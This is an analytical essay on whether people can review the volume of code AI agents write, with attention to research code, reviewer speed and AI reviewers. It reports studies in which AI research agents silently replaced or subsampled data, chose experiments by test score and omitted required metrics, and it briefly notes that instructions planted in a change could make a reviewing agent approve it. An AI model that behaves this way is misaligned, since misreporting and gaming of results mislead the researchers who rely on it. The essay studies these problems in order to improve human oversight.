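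Agent reviews are slower and less consistent than Monperrus suggests in calling them "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each. Results also vary between repeated reviews. Dong's auditor caught 10.7 per cent of the defective functions in one reading and 30.0 per cent in eight, but over those eight readings it also flagged 16.0 per cent of the correct functions. Even so, $25 is probably less than an hour of a developer's time costs.

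Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Yang and colleagues would let agents work alone only on narrow changes with minor consequences. They disagree mainly about the ordinary work in between, where Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient for new features and bug fixes. That is doubtful for bug fixes, where the odds of an agent in CRBugBench finding a bug were about half those for new features.

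### Errors shared by author and reviewer

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may repeat its own mistake. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using several independent agents, possibly based on different models. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

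In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Author | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed three solutions and broke three, which fits the idea that a model tends to miss its own mistakes. But Codex improved its own work considerably and made Claude's worse. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether a different model had written the solutions.

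Dong's results look like stronger evidence for having a different model review the code. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own scientific code, it caught 47 percentage points fewer of the defective programs than an OpenAI model did. It also flagged far fewer correct programs, so the gap was partly due to leniency. The tests on general code show how much leniency can matter. A stronger Claude model blocked fewer defective functions than the OpenAI model, but flagged more of them when Dong also counted minor findings.

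In Song's experiment, one review by the author's model and one by another company's model together found 56.7 per cent of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the author's model found 42.7 per cent. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may again come from using a more capable reviewer.

Using a different model to review the code will not help if both models rely on the same false premise. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described what the condition was supposed to do. When an agent writes the code, it often writes the comment and description too. Someone could also plant instructions in a change to make the reviewing agent approve it, and Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this.

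### What is left for the human reader

An AI reviewer that goes first could let people read fewer lines. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent said they were selective about what they looked at within a change. Skipping lines is safe only if they contain few serious bugs, which none of these studies measured.

An AI reviewer's approval should reassure people only somewhat. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17 per cent of patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If the reviewer accepts 45 per cent of wrong patches and rejects 9 per cent of correct ones, about 9 per cent of the patches it accepts are still wrong. The approval roughly halves the risk, but a person who stops checking after it will accept the remaining wrong patches.

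In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how AI comments affect what reviewers find. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of programs of 75 to 528 lines with planted problems, mostly in maintainability. They did each review without help, with comments from GPT-4, or with a list of every planted problem that was presented as an automatic review.

| | No AI comments | GPT-4 comments | Complete list |
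|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average review time, minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's comments covered 42 per cent of the planted problems on average. If the developers had also found half of the rest, their reviews would have contained about 71 per cent. The shortfall may mean that they searched less, or that GPT-4 mainly found problems they would have spotted anyway. Reviewers with AI comments tended to stay near the lines those comments pointed to, and this narrower spread suggests that they searched less.

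The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published standard error, GPT-4's help could have changed a 50 per cent chance of finding a problem to anywhere between about 33 and 66 per cent. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. Reviewers given the complete list kept nearly all of the correct comments, which suggests that better comments would help. But the list contained no false alarms, so this result does not show how well people reject bad comments.

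Checking comments also takes time. Even the complete list did not make reviews faster, though the differences in review time were not statistically significant. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites an industrial study in which developers resolved 73.8 per cent of automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of reviewers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This would keep the reviewer's search independent of the AI's, but the reviewer would still have to read the whole change.

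## Applying the limits to AI-written research code

Nearly all the evidence on reading speed and change size comes from software products or programming exercises. Researchers write code to answer a question, such as whether a new training method makes a model more accurate, and they need a result they can trust. The limits on human attention should apply to research code too, because a reviewer who reads 2,500 lines an hour has about a second and a half for each line, whatever the lines do. But research code differs in how much a missed defect matters and in whether anyone will notice it.

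### How research code differs

Fagan could work out the effectiveness of reviews from later use because product code runs many times and users complain when it fails. A laboratory can't do this with research code. A researcher may run an analysis once, write down the result and never open the code again, so a defect may never be found.

Some defects, such as a misspelled variable name, stop the program, so the researcher notices them at once and fixes them. The dangerous defects leave a plausible result. In machine learning, researchers hold back part of their data, the test set, to measure how well a trained model handles examples it has not seen. If a mistake lets test examples into the training data, the program runs normally but reports a better score than it should. Code that computes the wrong metric, or measure of success, also runs without crashing.

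Errors of this kind can last a long time, even in work that many people rely on. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of progress. For about a year and a half, its scores seemed to show ordinary progress. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) then reported that some of the tests were flawed and that the tasks had appeared in models' training data. Reading the test code slowly might have revealed a flawed test, but it would not have shown that the tasks were in the training data.

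The lines of a research program also differ greatly in importance. Hundreds may read files, handle options and draw charts, while a handful divide the data and compute the score. An error in that handful can reverse the finding. An error did similar damage in a set of AI-written mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A sign error had undermined one proof and the work that depended on it. In a research program, a wrong sign in a shared function would spread through a set of experiments in the same way.

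Research code that other people build on deserves the same care as a product, because its defects affect their results too. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) notes that many widely used research tools began as code accompanying a paper, written by small teams with minimal time for testing.

Some research code is also easy to check without reading much of it. The Decoder reports that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology model from one machine-learning library to another. A researcher can check this kind of change by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This doesn't work for a new experiment, because there is no old version to compare against and the researcher does not know the right answer in advance.

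### Errors in research run by AI

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training. To detect leakage, they flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A model that has not seen those labels can get only about 80 or 70 per cent of them right, so a higher score shows that something has gone wrong.

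Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, but in seven of the 40 runs a system used only a sample of the data it had been given or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Four of the seven reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent, which might make a reader suspicious. The other three reported 66, 71 and 80.3 per cent, which would not stand out in a paper. A single line of code that keeps only the first thousand rows of a file is enough to cause such an error.

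Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported, which defeats the purpose of holding back test data. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment in 49 per cent of trials, up from none with the original scores. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A reviewer could read every line of the chosen experiment's code at any speed and find no mistake, because the fault is in choosing among several experiments by test score.

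In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 also reported neither of the two success metrics it had been told to use. These rates come from only two systems, running on models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The kinds of error are still useful to know, because none of them makes a program fail.

Luo and colleagues then asked what an auditor needs to see to detect such faults. They gave an AI model 200 projects for each type of fault, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

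| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance overall when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74 per cent, but Luo and colleagues supplied them together, so it isn't clear how much the code contributed. They also planted many of the faults by hand, and real ones may be harder to spot. Even with both the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about a fifth of the auditor's warnings would be correct, and a person would have to go through the code to find out which.

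### How much code there is to read

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much the company's own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI reports from it that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that in October they completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The completion rate was 23 per cent in March, although researchers had also changed what they delegated. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August.

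Neither hours of agent activity nor output tokens (pieces of generated text) translate directly into lines of code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the charts in the November report as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If that reading is right, each experiment now comes with much more code for a reviewer to check.

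Researchers also spend time on agents' work before anyone reviews it. In the September report, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, so a task with a silent error might count as a success.

### One day's code and four hours to read it

Suppose that agents write 10,000 new lines of code in a day and one person can read carefully for four hours, split into two sessions to respect Fagan's two-hour limit. At 200 LOC per hour, reading everything would take 50 hours, or more than twelve days at four hours a day. To finish in four hours, that person would have to read 2,500 LOC per hour.

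Ten thousand lines is a lot for one day. The median regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' data submitted about 270 lines per working day in the second quarter of 2026, but a researcher who runs several agents at once could plausibly reach 10,000. The arithmetic is the same for 2,000 lines and 48 minutes.

What share of the defects would the reader find? None of the experiments on reviewers came near this speed, so any answer is an extrapolation. One formula comes from search theory, which analysts developed in the Second World War to plan searches for submarines. It assumes that a searcher has the same chance of finding each hidden object in every minute of searching. The number still hidden then falls by a constant proportion per minute, which gives

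share found = 1 − exp(−*kt*)

Here *t* is the reading time in hours per KLOC and *k* measures how good the reader is at finding defects. In Paulk's course data, students who reviewed C programs at 200 LOC per hour or slower found about 52 per cent of the defects. Setting 52 per cent at *t* = 5 gives

*k* = −ln(0.48) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.147

At 2,500 LOC per hour, *t* is 0.4, and the predicted share is 1 − exp(−0.147 × 0.4), or about 6 per cent.

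Extending Paulk's straight line gives a very different answer. If each hour per KLOC adds 3 to 4 percentage points, going from 5 hours to 0.4 lowers the share of defects found from 52 per cent to between 34 and 38 per cent. At Paulk's lowest estimate, 2 points per hour, the share falls only to 43 per cent.

If the code has 25 defects per KLOC, the day's work contains 250. The exponential formula predicts that about 236 will remain, and the straight line predicts between 154 and 166 at 3 to 4 points per hour. How best to spend the four hours depends heavily on which prediction is more accurate.

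### Why neither extrapolation is safe

At 3 to 4 percentage points per hour, the straight line implies that someone who spends no time on the code would find 32 to 37 per cent of the defects. It also conflicts with the students' recorded times, which included making corrections. Finding 34 per cent of 250 defects means correcting about 84 of them, which at five minutes each takes seven hours, not four.

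The exponential curve gives a sensible answer for zero hours but fits Paulk's slope badly. It implies that a sixth hour per KLOC adds nearly 7 percentage points, while Paulk's estimates are between 2 and 4. A variant that assumes readers can never find about 41 per cent of the defects, however slowly they read, can match both the 52 per cent and a slope of 3 points per hour. This variant predicts that a reader finds about 9 per cent of the defects at 2,500 LOC per hour.

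The formula's main assumption is also doubtful, because some defects are harder to see than others. A quick reader will find more than the formula predicts if some defects are obvious, but may find almost none if finding them requires understanding a whole function first. The starting figure of 52 per cent is uncertain too, because it is an average that includes students who read much more slowly than 200 LOC per hour and were reviewing small programs they had written themselves.

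The table compares the results from faster reviews, described earlier, with both formulas, using a slope of 3 to 4 points per hour for the straight line. These results do not establish which formula is right.

| Reviews | LOC per hour | Exponential | Straight line | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jEdit experiment, small change | 220 | 49% | 50–51% | 59% |
| jEdit experiment, large change B | 520 | 25% | 40–43% | 35% |
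| jEdit experiment, large change A | 1,230 | 11% | 35–39% | 35% |
| Business software, author alone | 332 | 36% | 44–46% | 25% |
| Avionics, author alone | 709 | 19% | 38–41% | 14% |

The jEdit results for large change A are close to the straight line, and the avionics results are closer to the exponential curve. But defects were unusually common in the jEdit code, which may have made fast reading seem more effective than it is. The avionics developers also relied on a scanning tool. The fastest speed in the table is half what the reader in the example would need, and nobody kept it up for four hours.

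### Reading some of the code slowly

The reader could instead spend the four hours on 800 lines at 200 LOC per hour and leave the other 9,200 unread. If defects are spread evenly, the 800 lines contain 8 per cent of them. Finding 52 per cent of those would catch about 4 per cent of all the defects, which is less than either formula predicts for skimming all 10,000 lines.

This holds for any curve on which each extra hour of reading finds fewer defects than the hour before. The first minutes on unread code then find more than further minutes on code the reader has already studied, so it is better to spread the time over all the code. Reading an arbitrary part slowly is better only if skimming the whole finds less than about 4 per cent of the defects, which would require detection to drop sharply at some speed below 2,500 LOC per hour. Such a drop is plausible, since nobody can follow a program's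 logic at a second and a half per line. But neither Paulk nor the other studies found a clear point at which performance changed.

The comparison changes if the reader can choose lines with more than their share of defects. For slow reading to match skimming, the 800 lines would need to contain 11 per cent of all defects under the exponential formula, or 65 to 73 per cent under the straight line. Almost any sensible guess about where the difficult code is would meet the lower requirement, but the higher one would need defects to be extremely concentrated.

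Under the exponential formula, the reader should stay with the worst part of the code until its remaining defects are as sparse as those in the unread part. After four hours on the 800 lines, 48 per cent of their defects remain, so the reader should spend all four hours there if those lines started with more than about twice the defect density of the others.

Counting defects equally makes less sense for research code, where the reader mainly wants to know whether the finding is right. If 500 of the 10,000 lines load and split the data, compute the metric and choose which runs to report, the reader can spend the four hours on only these lines, at 125 LOC per hour. The exponential formula predicts that they will find 69 per cent of the defects there, and the straight-line formula predicts 61 to 64 per cent. If they skim all 10,000 lines instead, the predictions for the same defects fall to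 6 per cent and 34 to 38 per cent respectively. Slow reading now finds more of these defects under both formulas, provided the reader has picked the right 500 lines.

The 9,500 unread lines may still affect the result. For example, a function that saves intermediate results might keep using an old file after the data changes. Unread code is a risk in products too. The survey of review research by Yang and colleagues cites a finding that unreviewed changes were twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. As a precaution, a reviewer could spend a few minutes checking the remaining code for anything that touches the data or the score.

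### Remedies

Teams can change the size of each submission, the total amount of code, the reading order, the help reviewers get from the author, or the number of reviewers. The effect on reading time is easy to calculate for three of these.

| Version of the example | Hours per KLOC | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines, one reader | 0.4 | 6% | 34–38% |
| The same lines as ten changes | 0.4 | 6% | 34–38% |
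| The same lines, shared by two readers | 0.8 | 11% | 35–39% |
| 2,000 lines, one reader | 2 | 25% | 40–43% |

Splitting the 10,000 lines into smaller changes adds no reading time, and in di Biase's small experiment it did not help reviewers find more defects. For research code, putting the evaluation code in its own change would still be useful, because it is easier to overlook when mixed with charts and file handling. However, some data leaks result from two changes combined, so reviewers could miss them when reading each change separately. One change might rescale all the data using its overall average, and another might then divide it into training and test sets. Each looks correct alone, but together they pass information about the test set into training.

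**Writing less code** is the only remedy that reduces the work. If the agent can run the same experiment with 2,000 lines, perhaps by calling an established library and leaving out options nobody asked for, the reader has five times as long for each line. At 25 defects per KLOC, the code would also start with 50 defects instead of 250, and by the exponential formula about 37 would remain after review instead of 236. These figures assume that shorter code has no more defects per line, which may be wrong if the agent writes very dense code, as a strict line-count target would encourage. None of the studies described here tested whether asking agents for less code improves review, but the case for trying it is strong because the gain does not depend on which formula is right.

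**Ordering by importance.** Fregnan's reviewers found one defect much less often when its file came last, so putting the lines that determine the result first should help with almost no extra work, but it can be hard to know which lines those are. An AI author can suggest an order, but if it has misunderstood the experiment, it may put its own mistake near the bottom. A reader can avoid relying on the author by starting at the reported number and working backwards through the code that produced it to the original data. Reviewers could also give more time to agents or tasks with a poor record, though the evidence for this is weak. In one of Paulk's regressions for C programs, extra review time was associated with a larger fall in test defects for students whose earlier programs had more of them, but the C++ data did not show this.

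**Explanations from the AI author.** The Cisco data could not show whether authors' notes help reviewers or mislead them. There is more reason to worry about being misled in AI-run research, where the paper is the system's explanation of what it did. Some of the papers in Luo and colleagues' experiment did not mention that the system had replaced the data. An explanation can help the reader find the code that divides the data, but the reader should then check the code itself. Records of what the program did, such as the number of rows it loaded or a list of every run it tried, are better evidence. Checking them takes minutes and can reveal a discarded run that the reader could not find by reading the code.

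Reading the 10,000 lines at 200 LOC per hour would take 12 or 13 people four hours each. They should divide the lines between them, because the Lucent experiment found no benefit from having four people inspect the same code instead of two. But dividing the code makes it harder to notice a leak that involves several parts, so one person should still follow the data from beginning to end.

Companies may struggle to find even a second reader. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They conclude that review had become a bottleneck that kept some of the gains in coding from producing more finished software. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates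 that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, and no laboratory can recruit readers nearly that fast.

Colleagues can't solve the problem by reading one another's code either. If each member of a team reviews code for four hours a day at 200 lines per hour, the team can read 800 lines per person per day, however it divides the work. If each member's agents write 10,000 lines a day, at least 92 per cent of them will go unread or be read faster than that.
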